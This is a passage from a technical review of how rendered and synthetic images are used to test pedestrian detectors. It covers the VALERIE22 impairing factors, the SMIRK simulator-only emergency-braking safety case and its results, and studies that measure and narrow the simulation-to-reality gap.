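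Grau and Hagn (2023) released images from this work in *VALERIE22*, with details on each pedestrian's distance, occlusion and contrast. In one sample entry, a person 70 metres away would cover 315 pixels if unobstructed, but another object hides 309 of them, giving an occlusion rate of 98 percent. According to Hagn's figures, the dataset has about 19,000 frames in eight sequences, but more than half the frames belong to one sequence that repeats 700 scenes at different morning hours. The houses and road signs are European, and the sequence descriptions include some night scenes but no rain or fog.

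### Predicting which pedestrians a detector should find

A miss is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the person was to detect. If only six pixels are visible, no detector could be expected to succeed. Hagn and Grau therefore defined ten "visual detection impairing factors", properties of a person in an image that can make detection harder:

- Four numbers describe the bounding box: its height, its width, and the horizontal and vertical position of its centre.
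- Distance to the camera and the number of visible pixels describe how large the person appears.
- The occlusion rate is the share of the person's pixels that other objects hide.
- Three measures describe contrast. The simplest is the distance between the average colour of the person and that of a five-pixel border around them. Another divides the person into 12 segments and averages their contrasts, and the last uses only the person's outline.

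The next step was to train a classifier to predict from these factors alone whether a detector should find someone. The researchers ran a pedestrian detector, trained on rendered images, on another set of rendered scenes and recorded which people it found. A small neural network then learned to predict the outcome from the ten numbers. On data held back from its training, it reached an F1 score of 0.93. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found, and its maximum is 1.)

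The researchers then used further rendered scenes to test two detectors trained on real street images, one on CityPersons and one on EuroCity Persons. They looked for people that the classifier rated as detectable but a detector missed. Size, occlusion and contrast did not explain these misses, so the researchers attributed them to gaps in the detector's training data.

Across the varied scenes, the CityPersons detector repeatedly missed 23 of about 150 human figures, and the EuroCity Persons detector repeatedly missed 15. Both often missed a man in traditional Arab clothing and had trouble with kneeling and sitting figures, especially children. A child sitting in the road is an obvious safety concern, and an average over all pedestrians could easily hide this weakness.

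In some cases the detector drew a box that overlapped the labelled box too little to count as a detection. For one woman with a luggage trolley, the renderer's label included the trolley, while the CityPersons detector drew a tighter box around her body. The miss came at least partly from the labelling rule, so it would be a mistake to collect more photographs of people with trolleys on this evidence alone.

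The other misses also have two possible explanations. The classifier learned what is detectable from a detector trained on rendered people, while the detectors under test had learned from photographs. These detectors may have missed the man in Arab clothing because such clothing was rare in their training data, or because the renderer drew the fabric badly. The experiment does not justify Hagn's claim that reducing the reality gap can guarantee that the flaws come from the model or its training data. Both detectors found many other figures from the same renderer, which gives the claim some support, but the researchers did not check it directly by running the detectors on photographs of kneeling children or people in similar clothing.

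### How strongly each factor was linked to misses

Hagn and Grau grouped the rendered pedestrians by each factor and calculated each group's miss rate. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each factor and the miss rate. A value of 1 means the miss rate always rises with the factor, -1 means it always falls, and 0 means there is no consistent direction.

| Factor | Correlation with miss rate |
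|---|---:|
| Distance | 0.995 |
| Visible pixels | -0.995 |
| Occlusion rate | 0.993 |
| Contrast of the whole person | -0.953 |
| Box height | -0.886 |
| Box width | -0.744 |
| Contrast by segments | -0.451 |
| Contrast along the outline | -0.343 |
| Vertical position | 0.093 |
| Horizontal position | 0.017 |

The order is plausible, but a Spearman correlation measures how consistently the miss rate rises or falls with a factor, not by how much. A factor that steadily raises the miss rate from 1 to 2 percent can score as high as one that raises it from 1 to 90 percent. The table also does not isolate causes, because the researchers used randomly composed scenes instead of changing one factor at a time, and some factors vary together. A distant person, for example, has fewer visible pixels. The researchers drew no conclusion about vertical position because the camera angle was fixed and the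 streets were flat.

The numbers come from rendered people and a detector trained on rendered people. The only check on real pedestrians was indirect. Hagn and Grau estimated the same factors for people in CityPersons and gave more weight in training to those who resembled the people missed in the rendered scenes. For a person with factors o, the weight was

w = 1 / (1 + d(o, m))

where m is the average of the missed rendered people and d is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each factor varies and how the factors are related.

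This training lowered the average miss rate on all CityPersons validation pedestrians from 26.89 to 25.35 percent. Using visible pixels alone lowered it to 25.93 percent, a drop more than half as large. So the rendered misses helped to identify real people worth more attention in training. But for heavily occluded people the miss rate rose from 27.47 to 28.39 percent. The researchers attribute this partly to their rendered data, which excluded anyone more than 80 percent hidden, and partly to inaccurate estimates on real images. For instance, they estimated distance by assuming that everyone is 1.75 metres tall, which would place a child 1.10 metres tall 16 metres away instead of 10.

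A better check would have been to calculate the miss rate on real data for each level of occlusion, size and contrast, and compare those curves with the ones from rendered scenes. The training result cannot replace this, because a factor can be useful for selecting examples even if the simulator gets the size of its effect wrong.

The factors also help show what a rendered dataset lacks. Hagn reduced the ten factors to two dimensions, drew an outline around the rendered VALERIE pedestrians and counted the real CityPersons pedestrians outside it. With a moderately tight outline, 70 real pedestrians lay outside with one rendered sequence and 35 with four. This supports a claim about how well the rendered data covers the ten factors, but not about other properties such as clothing and pose.

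### When an effect carries over to real streets

A claim about how a factor changes the miss rate requires less accuracy from a simulator than a claim about the rate itself. Suppose dimming the street lamps raises the simulated miss rate from 4 to 10 percent, while the real rate rises from 9 to 15 percent. The simulator underestimates both rates by five points but gets the six-point increase right, because a constant reality gap cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other.

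The gap may not be constant, however. If a real camera produces noise in the dark that the renderer leaves out, the real miss rate might rise from 9 to 30 percent. The simulated results would still show that dim lamps are worse, but would greatly understate the difference. In other cases, they could even show an effect in the wrong direction. The noise experiment suggests this is possible, since the direction of its effect depended on the noise in the training images.

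So the factor has to affect real images as it does rendered ones, and its effect must not depend on something missing from the simulation. The clothing example shows that such dependence can be strong. For one model, changing the clothing from shiny to matte had a large effect when the clothing was dark and almost none when it was bright. If a renderer can produce only shiny cloth, a test that uses it might miss the problem completely, however carefully the team varies everything else.

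A team can search for these interactions systematically within the simulator. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) uses fractional factorial designs, which test a selected fraction of all combinations, and then calculates how much of the variation in the model's error each factor explains. Seven factors with two settings each have 2^7, or 128, combinations, but a fractional design can use 16. With fewer combinations tested, some joint effects become indistinguishable from one another. The approach was tested on simple shapes and computer-generated scenes. No such design can uncover an interaction with something the renderer does not simulate, such as water drops on the lens.

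### Changing real images

One way to reduce this problem is to start with a real image and change as little as possible. Pais, Faccio and colleagues did this for people in low light (*Making the Discrete Continuous*, 2026). They used RAW images, the unprocessed measurements of a camera sensor, and calculated how many electrons each pixel had collected. They could then simulate less light and add the noise this sensor would produce in the dark.

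The detector performed about equally well at all light levels on the original images. But fewer than 100 of the 9,650 people in the test data averaged below 100 electrons per pixel, so there was little evidence about real darkness. The researchers then made darkened copies of 500 well-lit people at each light level they wanted to test. Mean average precision, which averages the detector's score over several IoU limits, fell from 30 percent at 1,000 electrons per pixel to 10 percent or less at 10, and the detector found nobody below 3.5.

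Pais and colleagues also compared detection scores on artificially darkened images of people with scores on real dark images of people of similar size and brightness. Most scores agreed within their margins of error, and adding realistic noise matched the real results more closely than only dimming the pixels. The scores differed at an IoU threshold of 0.8, possibly because the labels on the real dark images were less accurate. The comparison is good evidence that the darkening method is realistic, but it does not confirm the failure below 3.5 electrons. For the comparison, the researchers adjusted the camera's amplification to match the dark photographs, but the failure occurred without that adjustment. The real test set also had almost no people that dark.

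*ReactBench-AD* (2026) adds a rendered person or car to a real street scene, in the vehicle's path, and tests whether complete driving models react, using the original scene as a comparison. An ordinary object detector found the inserted objects in 99.3 percent of the edited front-camera images, so a model's failure to react cannot be blamed on the objects being unrecognizable. The rendered figures may still be easier to detect than real people.

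### Searching for failures with generated images

Other researchers used image generators to vary the scenes. *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (2023) proposed testing detectors on synthetic images to find narrow groups of cases where they regularly fail. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) used 1,200 street scenes in which the researchers controlled the position, angle, type, colour and size of every car. On the difficult two-car scenes it found, YOLOv5x6 did worse than two other detectors, despite its excellent results on standard benchmarks.

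Newer searches produce failures easily, but confirming those failures on real images is still difficult. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) used a diffusion model to generate road scenes meant to cause errors, and 6.58 percent of them did. The scenes that caused errors were at least as similar to the starting image as the others, which the paper takes as a sign that they were not highly unrealistic. This is weak evidence, because a detector can react to details that barely affect a similarity score, and some images did contain odd road markings or objects.

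*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) inserted generated objects into real street images to test detectors that search for whatever a text prompt names. The detectors missed real objects as well as generated ones. Misses depended more on an object's position than on its kind, and they clustered in certain parts of the image. The researchers suggest that future work put real objects in those places to show whether the detector is weak there or the generator blends objects in badly there.

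A team can also look for a suspected weakness in the real images it already has. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) avoid generated images partly because such images may introduce biases of their own. They use CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to label real pedestrians by properties from the ODD, and then search for combinations of these properties with many errors.

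The labels are unreliable for small or hidden people, which can make a detector's weakness look smaller than it is. If a detector misses 40 percent of crouching people and 10 percent of others, but only 60 percent of the people labelled as crouching really are, the observed miss rate for that label is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10, or 28 percent. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for such errors using the measured accuracy of the labels. The correction is simplest if the labelling model and the detector make mistakes independently. Their experiments show that this is not always true; a person half hidden in the dark, for example, is difficult for both.

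The best recent figures on how often simulated failures recur in reality come from robotics. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) searched in simulation for small patches of image noise that make a wheeled robot steer wrongly, then tested a selection on the physical robot. Of the cases that failed in simulation, 95 percent also failed in reality. But simulation had predicted only 67 percent of the real failures; in the rest, the robot had passed in simulation. The second figure depends on how many apparently harmless cases the researchers selected, and neither figure applies directly to missed pedestrians. A team that takes only its simulated failures to the test track could measure the first figure but would miss the real failures that simulation didn't predict.

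## SMIRK: a safety case confined to a simulator

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that RISE, a Swedish public research institute, developed with several companies. Its complete safety case covers use only in a simulator, so nobody has to show that the test results hold on real streets. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the argument and its evidence in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* because researchers had no complete open example to study. The code and images are also available, so an outsider can trace a requirement from its first wording to the final test result.

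### A braking system for one country road

SMIRK runs in ESI Pro-SiVIC, a commercial simulator that supplies the virtual car, its sensors and the road. Socha, Borg and Henriksson (2022), in *SMIRK*, name four core components: a radar sensor, a single camera, a YOLOv5 detector and an anomaly detector. They work in sequence:

1. The radar picks up an object ahead, and software calculates the time until the car would hit it.
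2. If that time is under four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5, which looks for a pedestrian.
3. If YOLOv5 reports one, the anomaly detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. If it does, a few simple rules (pedestrians do not fly, for instance) provide a last check, and the car brakes with full force.

The anomaly detector is meant to stop the car from braking for things that are not people. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar images well, so a large error suggests that the object is unlike anything in the training data. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it ignores that object from then on. The developers switched the check off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it was unreliable.

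The ODD is a straight single-lane road through green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. The car drives at up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The developers chose these ideal conditions because they wanted to finish a whole safety case, which is still long.

### From one sentence to numerical limits

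The project followed AMLAS, six-stage guidance by Hawkins and colleagues. Developers first decide which of the system's safety requirements the machine-learning component has to meet, and then translate these into requirements for the model. The next three stages cover the data, the training and the verification. In the last stage, they put the model into the full system and test it there. Each stage comes with a GSN pattern, and the six stages together require 34 documents and other items, such as test logs and datasets.

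SMIRK's top requirement is that the car brakes automatically if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A workshop on hazards divided this requirement in two. If the "if" part fails, the car misses a pedestrian, which can easily be fatal, but the driver can still brake. If the "only if" part fails, the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it.

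To limit missed pedestrians, the component must identify people in all valid scenarios once the time to collision is under four seconds. Since no detector is perfect, the team added numerical limits, such as missing at most 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres. The component must also find upright people regardless of their size, appearance or pose.

Borg and colleagues adapted most of the limits from earlier research. They took the requirement of 93 percent accuracy within 80 metres from a worked example in AMLAS and checked in simulation that it suited SMIRK, but they did not derive it from an acceptable number of accidents. Meeting the limits therefore shows that the detector performs as specified, but not that the specification was strict enough.

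The requirement about appearance led to a data requirement that the images show every type of pedestrian in the ODD. The team took these types from the simulator's object catalogue, which contained eight figures: men and women in three styles of clothing, a boy in jeans and a sweatshirt, and a male construction worker. There are no girls, female construction workers or old people with walking sticks, but this does not count as a gap in the safety case because they are outside the ODD.

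A script then moved each figure through the same 616 scenarios. For people crossing the road, it combined four speeds, seven angles and ten distances, which gives 280 scenarios for each side. In the other 56, the figure walks or runs along the road, towards the car or away from it. Eight figures times 616 scenarios makes 4,928.

The team used different figures for training and testing in the image datasets. They trained YOLOv5 on three adults: a man in casual clothes, a man in a business suit and a woman in business casual. The developers used two other adults for their own tests. Engineers from the company Infotiv, who had not worked on the model, used the last three figures for the final verification: a businesswoman, the construction worker and the child.

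### The limits and the results

The verification data contained 208,884 images. For the four main limits, Borg and colleagues report results for YOLOv5 alone and for YOLOv5 with the anomaly detector:

| Measure | Limit | YOLOv5 alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
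| False detections per 1,000 images within 80 m | at most 1 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| Runs of five images with more than one miss, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

(The percentages of people found and missed divide by all images, including the few without a pedestrian. With the usual definition of the miss rate, the second row would read 0.19 and 3.4 percent.)

YOLOv5 alone exceeded the limit on false detections, which Borg and colleagues acknowledge and give as the reason for the anomaly detector. With the anomaly detector, the component exceeded the limit in the last row. The written requirement is that 99 percent of five-image runs contain no more than one miss, which allows 1 percent of bad runs. In the results, however, Borg and colleagues compare 2.3 percent with a limit of 3 percent and count the requirement as met, without explaining the change. Neither version therefore met every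 requirement as written, although Borg and colleagues conclude that all of them are satisfied.

The component met the other two numerical requirements easily. Its largest error in locating a pedestrian was 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50, and it processed images faster than the required ten per second.

The anomaly detector improved one kind of error at the expense of the other. Within 80 metres, it cut false detections from 330 to 23, but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Borg and colleagues also divided the results into slices, which show who these people were:

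| Slice (all distances) | Images | Misses, YOLOv5 alone | Misses with anomaly detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Woman (businesswoman) | 69,291 | 74 | 87 |
| Man (construction worker) | 69,292 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Child | 69,301 | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Walking | 149,617 | 3,538 | 5,134 |
| Running | 58,267 | 716 | 1,882 |
| Partly outside the image | 1,031 | 165 | 226 |

The component missed the child most often, but over 90 percent of those misses occurred more than 80 metres away, where the child covers only a few pixels and none of the limits apply. Borg and colleagues call the child the most troublesome slice and check it separately. Within 50 metres, the component missed the child in 0.81 percent of images.

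They do not report the same check for the construction worker, whose result is worse. The anomaly detector's added misses all occurred within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of him. Each figure went through the same scenarios, so he appears in about a third of the 92,592 images at this range. That puts his miss rate a little above 8 percent, over the 7 percent limit that the component meets on average. The anomaly detector probably treated him as something other than a person because he looks unlike the two men and one woman in the training data. A car could well meet a road worker on a country road.

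This finding is useful even without real data, because it supports the claim that SMIRK has a weakness when run in its simulator, and an engineer could fix that weakness there. It also shows that the number of images can be a poor measure of evidence. The verification set has more than 200,000 images, but its sample size is three when the question is whether the component copes with unfamiliar people.

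The team finally tested the whole system, with the car moving and braking. Six properties, such as the pedestrian's starting point and the car's speed, gave 2,430 combinations. The team selected 25 scenarios that cover every pair of values, a weaker criterion than the three-wise plan in SynPeDS. SMIRK braked at the earliest possible moment in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres in front of the car, which left too little time to stop. SMIRK braked for the construction worker in all four scenarios where he appeared, so these tests did not reveal the problem found in the image results. SMIRK also never braked for a geometric shape in the 13 scenarios designed to trigger this error.

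### How the argument deals with reality

In the GSN diagrams, the test results support a claim that the model meets its safety requirements on the verification data. The diagrams also include claims that the verification data are sufficient for the ODD and that the test platform is representative of the operational platform, where the system will be used. This last claim has the same role as the transfer goal that had no evidence in the example of the rendered night.

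For SMIRK the claim is almost trivially true, because the developers trained and tested the model on images from Pro-SiVIC, and SMIRK operates in Pro-SiVIC. The paper cites its verification log as evidence for the claim. The log describes how the team kept testing separate from development, chose the slices and scored the boxes, but it does not compare platforms, since there is only one.

Limiting the safety case to a simulator is legitimate because the argument states that limit openly. But the argument leaves the reality gap as large as before, and it does not cover real pedestrians. RISE warns in its code repository that nobody may use SMIRK in a real vehicle under any circumstances.

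A later project would have to do more than add the missing comparison with real images, because the simulator shapes nearly every part of the case. The catalogue determines which pedestrians appear on the road. The requirement for processing speed names Pro-SiVIC. When choosing scenarios for the system tests, the team excluded any that it could not script in the simulator. If the context changed from Pro-SiVIC to a real country road, the claim that the data are sufficient would fail along with the claim about the platform.

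Other people's summaries of the result can also easily lose its limited context. AI Sweden hosts the images, and its web page *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* describes the argument and its 34 items as "proof" that the component has achieved its safety goals. The page mentions the highly restricted ODD just before this, and elsewhere that the images are synthetic, but a reader could easily take the sentence to be about a car.

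### Grey shapes in place of everything else

Testing for ghost braking requires negative examples, which are images of things that are not pedestrians and that the car should not brake for. On a real road these include deer, bins, statues and shadows. SMIRK's developers had five grey shapes from the simulator's catalogue: a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder.

Borg and colleagues list the limited variety of simulated scenes among their main lessons. Developers must add every object themselves, and the background hardly varies apart from moving clouds. A camera on a real car would record thousands of different objects without anyone having to think of them first. The researchers consider it an open question how to specify negative examples for synthetic data.

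The problem appears even inside the simulator. The cylinder was the only shape in the development data, and YOLOv5 could not tell shapes from people until the developers included it. They then set the confidence threshold to produce one false detection per 1,000 images, but in their tests, with cones and spheres, the rate was 4.2 per 1,000. So what the detector learned from a grey cylinder did not carry over well to a grey cone, and there is little reason to expect it to carry over to a deer. The anomaly detector did reject every shape it was given in the tests, but this was easy because plain grey solids look so different from people.

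The low rate of false detections looks more impressive than it is because about 96 percent of the verification images within 80 metres show a pedestrian. When a person is the only object on an empty road, the detector has hardly anything else to mistake for a pedestrian. In real traffic, most objects a radar picks up are not pedestrians, so the detector would have far more opportunities for false alarms.

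If YOLOv5 draws a box around a pedestrian but the box overlaps the label too little, the scoring counts a false detection, even though braking would be correct. In the developers' own tests, all 13 false detections that remained within 80 metres after the anomaly detector had removed the shapes were of this type. The false-detection figure therefore mixes harmless inaccuracies with dangerous mistakes, and a team that wants to measure ghost braking has to count the two separately.

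Claims about missed pedestrians are better supported, though still limited. A rendered person has roughly the shape, size and movements of a real one. Eight figures are too few, but a team can list the main ways in which people vary and add figures to cover what is missing. No such list exists for everything that is not a pedestrian. A grey pyramid also does not represent any particular object on the road, so rendering it more realistically would not make it resemble one.

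The radar adds to the difficulty. In the simulator, all pedestrians share one radar signature and all shapes share another, that of a simple sphere. Borg and colleagues say that more detailed signatures might have changed the system test results. Anyone can see whether a rendered figure looks like a person, but judging how realistic a radar signature is takes a sensor expert.

The evidence is therefore weakest for false detections of people, the hazard that the driver can do least about. However, real data are easiest to get for this hazard, because a team can record many hours of ordinary driving at no extra risk and check whether each detection was a real person.

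### What later users found

Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) reused the SMIRK images in *PCICF* to analyse pedestrian crossings in city traffic. They found that the dataset did not adequately represent what a vehicle could face at an inner-city junction, because it never shows more than one pedestrian. This is not a flaw in the original safety case, whose ODD excludes cities and second pedestrians, but it shows how easily data made for a narrow use can fall short for a new one.

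The extended dataset, MoreSMIRK, has 104 sequences with up to three people crossing from each side, which serve as a dictionary of crossings. Software detects and tracks the people in a real video, records when they pass through six zones in front of the car, and turns this into a pattern like a barcode. It then looks for the most similar pattern in the dictionary.

Gu and colleagues tried this on 158 sequences from PIE, a set of real street videos from Canada. For a single person crossing, the software picked the right entry in 85 percent of left-to-right cases and 80 percent of right-to-left cases. Most errors occurred because it failed to detect or filter distant people correctly. The synthetic sequences were useful here because the barcode comparison depends only on where people are at each moment, not on how the simulator draws their faces or coats. The experiment did not use SMIRK's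 own detector, so it provides no evidence of how often SMIRK would miss real people.

One error relevant to the grey shapes came from a video in which a tram passed with an advertisement on its side. The detector reported the person printed on the advertisement as a pedestrian, so the software rated a crossing by two people from opposite sides as more likely than the correct answer, one person crossing alone. A printed person is a particularly hard negative example because it has the face, clothes and proportions of a real one. None of SMIRK's tests contains anything like it, and SMIRK's anomaly detector might well accept it, because that detector rejects only what looks unfamiliar.

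### What a real car would need

Borg and colleagues did not analyse systematically how the case would change for a real vehicle. They expect that the requirements would largely carry over and that the stages for data and deployment would change the most. For the main parts of the case, the changes would look roughly like this:

| Part of the case | In SMIRK | For a real car |
|---|---|---|
| People in the ODD | Eight figures from the catalogue | Observations of who uses such roads, and accident statistics |
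| Other objects | Five grey shapes | Recordings of ordinary driving |
| Radar | One signature for people and one for shapes | Measurements with the car's own radar |
| Test platform | The simulator in which SMIRK operates | Evidence that the test results hold for the car's own camera and computer |
| Remaining software | Assumed to meet ISO 26262, the main standard for automotive electronics | Demonstrated compliance |

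A team would also have to re-examine the numerical limits. It would need to justify the 7 percent limit by the accidents that limit would lead to, and decide whether it applies to the average or to each group of people, a choice that matters, as SMIRK's construction worker shows.

An ODD limited to a single sunny road would hardly be enough for a product either. Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues report in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios* that Euro NCAP is expanding its assessments from 2026 to test how robust emergency braking is, so that the tests better reflect real traffic. Each extension of the ODD, such as to dusk or to a second pedestrian, would require new data and new verification. Other driver assistance systems in the same car could also affect SMIRK. The developers would probably have to rewrite the software too, since they chose Python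 for convenience and it is poorly suited to safety-critical use.

Borg and colleagues recommend two smaller steps for research: testing SMIRK in the real world under controlled conditions, and moving it to another simulator. Even changing simulators could affect the results, because members of the team had earlier run very similar scenarios in two simulators and obtained considerably different outcomes.

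## What makes up the reality gap and how better rendering narrows it

Members of the SMIRK team got different results from two simulators for similar scenarios. Such disagreement can come from differences in how the images look, what they show or how the objects in them are labelled. The same kinds of differences make up the gap between a simulator and a real street.

### Appearance, content and labels

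Appearance covers every difference between a rendered image and a photograph of exactly the same scene. Renderers often assume a pinhole camera, an idealised camera without a lens, so edges are perfectly sharp and dark areas have no noise. A real lens blurs the image and bends red and blue light slightly differently, which leaves coloured fringes near the image edges (chromatic aberration). The sensor adds noise, and the camera's exposure control determines which areas end up black or white. Appearance also includes materials such as matte clothing, which had a large effect on one of the models.

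Content is what the scenes contain, including how many different people appear, their clothes and poses, and the kind of street they are on. A simulated town with only 13 inhabitants would be a poor copy of a real one even if each person were rendered perfectly. Content also differs between real datasets, which is one reason a model trained in German cities does worse on American roads.

Differences in labeling can create a gap even when the detector behaves identically in both tests. Suppose it finds 95 of 100 clearly visible people, and 10 of another 40 who are tiny or almost hidden. A renderer labels all 140, so the miss rate is 35 out of 140, or 25 percent. In real images, human annotators may skip the 40 difficult people, which lowers the miss rate to 5 percent. The 10 difficult people the detector found would then count as false detections, because they have no label. Human labels also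 contain mistakes, and Hagn points out that separating these from the detector's mistakes is tedious and hard to automate.

### Separating appearance from content in drone images

The clearest attempt to separate appearance from content uses aerial rather than driving images. In *Deep Learning Based Vehicle Detection on Real and Synthetic Aerial Images*, Krump and Stütz (2023) flew a drone around parked vehicles on a university test field in 91 missions and took 4,516 pictures. They used the recorded flight data to render a synthetic duplicate of each picture. Since both images in a pair show the same scene, they differ mostly in appearance. For comparison, they also used UAVDT, a public set of real drone images of busy city roads.

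Krump and Stütz trained a YOLOv3 detector only on rendered images. It was almost perfect on new images from the same generator. Its average precision was 76 percent on real pictures of the test field, which the simulator had modelled in detail, but 12.5 percent on UAVDT. Because both of these test sets are real, Krump and Stütz attribute the difference between them to content. The detector also did somewhat better on synthetic duplicates of real photographs than on the photographs themselves, and this smaller difference is the appearance gap. The two real datasets come from different cameras, so the separation of content from appearance is imperfect.

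Changes to the training images support the explanation, because more variety helped only where it made those images more like the test scenes. The original rendered images contained one car each. Placing four in each image raised the average precision on UAVDT by almost 22 percentage points but slightly lowered it on the test field, where every picture shows a single vehicle. Increasing the number of car models from 80 to 466 made no significant difference on either.

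The gap also depended on whether the detector was trained on real or rendered images. A detector trained on real UAVDT images did similarly well on real and rendered test images, whereas the one trained on rendered images failed badly on some real ones. *Deep-learning Algorithmen für die Fahrzeugdetektion auf Luftbildern* (Krump, 2023), a German dissertation on the same work, presents this difference as one of its main findings. It is encouraging for safety tests, which usually use synthetic images to test a detector trained on real ones. However, the detector trained on real images generally scored higher on the rendered tests than on the real ones, which Krump and Stütz attribute to clearer features and fewer disturbances. In a safety test, those higher scores would produce false confidence.

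Krump and Stütz also found that a classifier could use statistics such as noise and colour to tell the photographs from their rendered duplicates almost without error, and that noise was by far the most important clue. They then took the detector trained on rendered images and trained a classifier to separate its correct results on the test field from its incorrect ones. For this task the dominant colours mattered, but noise and blur hardly did. The most obvious difference between real and rendered images is therefore not necessarily the one that causes errors.

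### Simulating a real camera

Hagn and Grau (2022), in *Optimized Data Synthesis for DNN Training and Validation by Sensor Artifact Simulation*, worked on appearance in street scenes. They took images rendered for KI Absicherung and added sensor artefacts, the imperfections that a lens and a sensor leave in a picture. Their software processes each image in a fixed order:

1. It blurs the image and distorts the red and blue channels in opposite directions, which produces coloured fringes.
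2. It adds random noise to the pixels.
3. It imitates automatic exposure by turning the brightest 2 percent of pixels white and scaling the rest to the usual range of 0 to 255.
4. It applies gamma correction, which raises each brightness value to a power γ. With γ below 1, this brings out detail in dark areas, where pedestrians on a shaded pavement may be.

Hagn and Grau estimated the settings from Cityscapes. They measured noise in about ten images with evenly coloured areas, and colour fringes on traffic signs near the edges of ten images. They had to approximate γ because the Cityscapes providers do not document how they converted brightness values.

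### Two distances between datasets

To improve such settings automatically, software needs a number that shows how far the synthetic images are from the real ones. A common choice is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). It uses InceptionV3, a network trained on ordinary photographs, to turn each image into a list of numbers that describe its visual features. It then compares the averages and the spread of these features in the two datasets:

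FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two datasets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary together, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The calculation uses neither labels nor the model that will work with the images.

Hagn and Grau instead used an earth mover's distance (EMD), which in general is the least work needed to reshape one pile of earth into another. Their piles consist of test scores. They trained one DeepLabV3+ model on synthetic images and another on Cityscapes, ran both on the same 500 real Cityscapes images and calculated the mIoU for each image. If each list of scores is sorted from lowest to highest, the distance is the average difference between scores at the same position:

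EMD = (1/n) × Σ |sᵢ − rᵢ|

where n is the number of images, and sᵢ and rᵢ are the i-th lowest scores of the models trained on synthetic and real images. If the first model scores 30, 50 and 70 percent on three images and the second scores 70, 80 and 90, the differences are 40, 30 and 20, and the EMD is 30.

Unlike the FID, this distance can differ depending on which dataset the model is trained on. A model trained on Mapillary Vistas, which contains images from many places and cameras, had an EMD of 1.4 on the American driving images of BDD100K. A model trained on BDD100K had an EMD of 10.4 on Mapillary Vistas. The FID between the two datasets is 29.7 in both directions, so it cannot show that training on Mapillary Vistas transfers much better to BDD100K than the reverse.

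The two measures also gave conflicting results for the camera simulation. After Hagn and Grau tuned it, the EMD fell on all five real datasets, meaning that the model trained on synthetic images had moved closer to the models trained on the real data. The FID fell on only two datasets and rose on the other three. Hagn and Grau conclude that the EMD indicates real performance and the FID does not.

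This comparison favours the EMD because the EMD is calculated from performance on real images. If the model trained on synthetic images scores lower at every position in the sorted lists, the EMD equals the difference between the two average scores. It also requires labelled real images and a newly trained model for every setting, so it can't serve as a low-effort substitute for a real test.

Sorting the scores also discards which image each score belongs to. If one model fails on all the night images and the other fails on an equal number of day images, the EMD between their scores can be zero, even though the two models would endanger different people.

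### What the tuning achieved

Hagn and Grau began with a model trained on the unaltered synthetic images. In each round, they applied the current camera settings to these images, trained the model on them for one more pass, tested it on Cityscapes and calculated the EMD. An optimiser then changed the settings, and the process repeated until further changes brought practically no improvement. The table shows the results on the Cityscapes validation images, with mIoU and IoU in percent:

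| Training images | mIoU over 11 classes | IoU for people | EMD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rendered, without artefacts | 40.37 | 51.27 | 32.67 |
| Rendered, random settings | 41.58 | 50.53 | 30.03 |
| Rendered, settings measured on Cityscapes | 44.71 | 59.22 | 29.84 |
| Rendered, tuned from random settings | 45.76 | 61.48 | 26.58 |
| Rendered, tuned from measured settings | 47.63 | 59.74 | 26.48 |
| Cityscapes | 81.56 | 82.55 | – |

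Hagn's dissertation summarises the improvement as "over 7%", meaning that mIoU rose by 7.26 percentage points, from 40.37 to 47.63 percent. This closes about 18 percent of the gap to the model trained on Cityscapes. For people, the gain was 8.5 points, or 27 percent of the gap. Cars and the road surface together account for about 60 percent of the overall gain.

The optimiser tuned the settings on the same 500 images used for the final scores, so these scores are probably a little too favourable. The lower EMD on the four other real datasets is better evidence that the artefacts help.

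The tuning's own contribution is less clear. Starting from the measured settings, the tuning changed the noise parameter from 3 to 3.0000005 and γ from 0.8 to 0.800001, yet the mIoU rose by almost three points. The published value for the colour fringes drops from 0.08 to 0.008, but this may be a misprint, since Hagn and Grau describe all the changes as slight. If it is a misprint, the extra training or chance could explain much of the rise.

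Similar EMDs also don't guarantee similar scores. The two tuned versions have almost identical distances, but the one that started from random settings scored 79.5 percent on cars and the other 64.1 percent.

Even after tuning, the model remained far behind the one trained on real images. A model trained on Synscapes, another rendered dataset, had an EMD of 20.6 on Cityscapes without this tuning. Hagn and Grau therefore expect that closing the rest of the gap will require changing other things, such as the colours, objects and complexity of the scenes.

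### Human figures, frames and street layout

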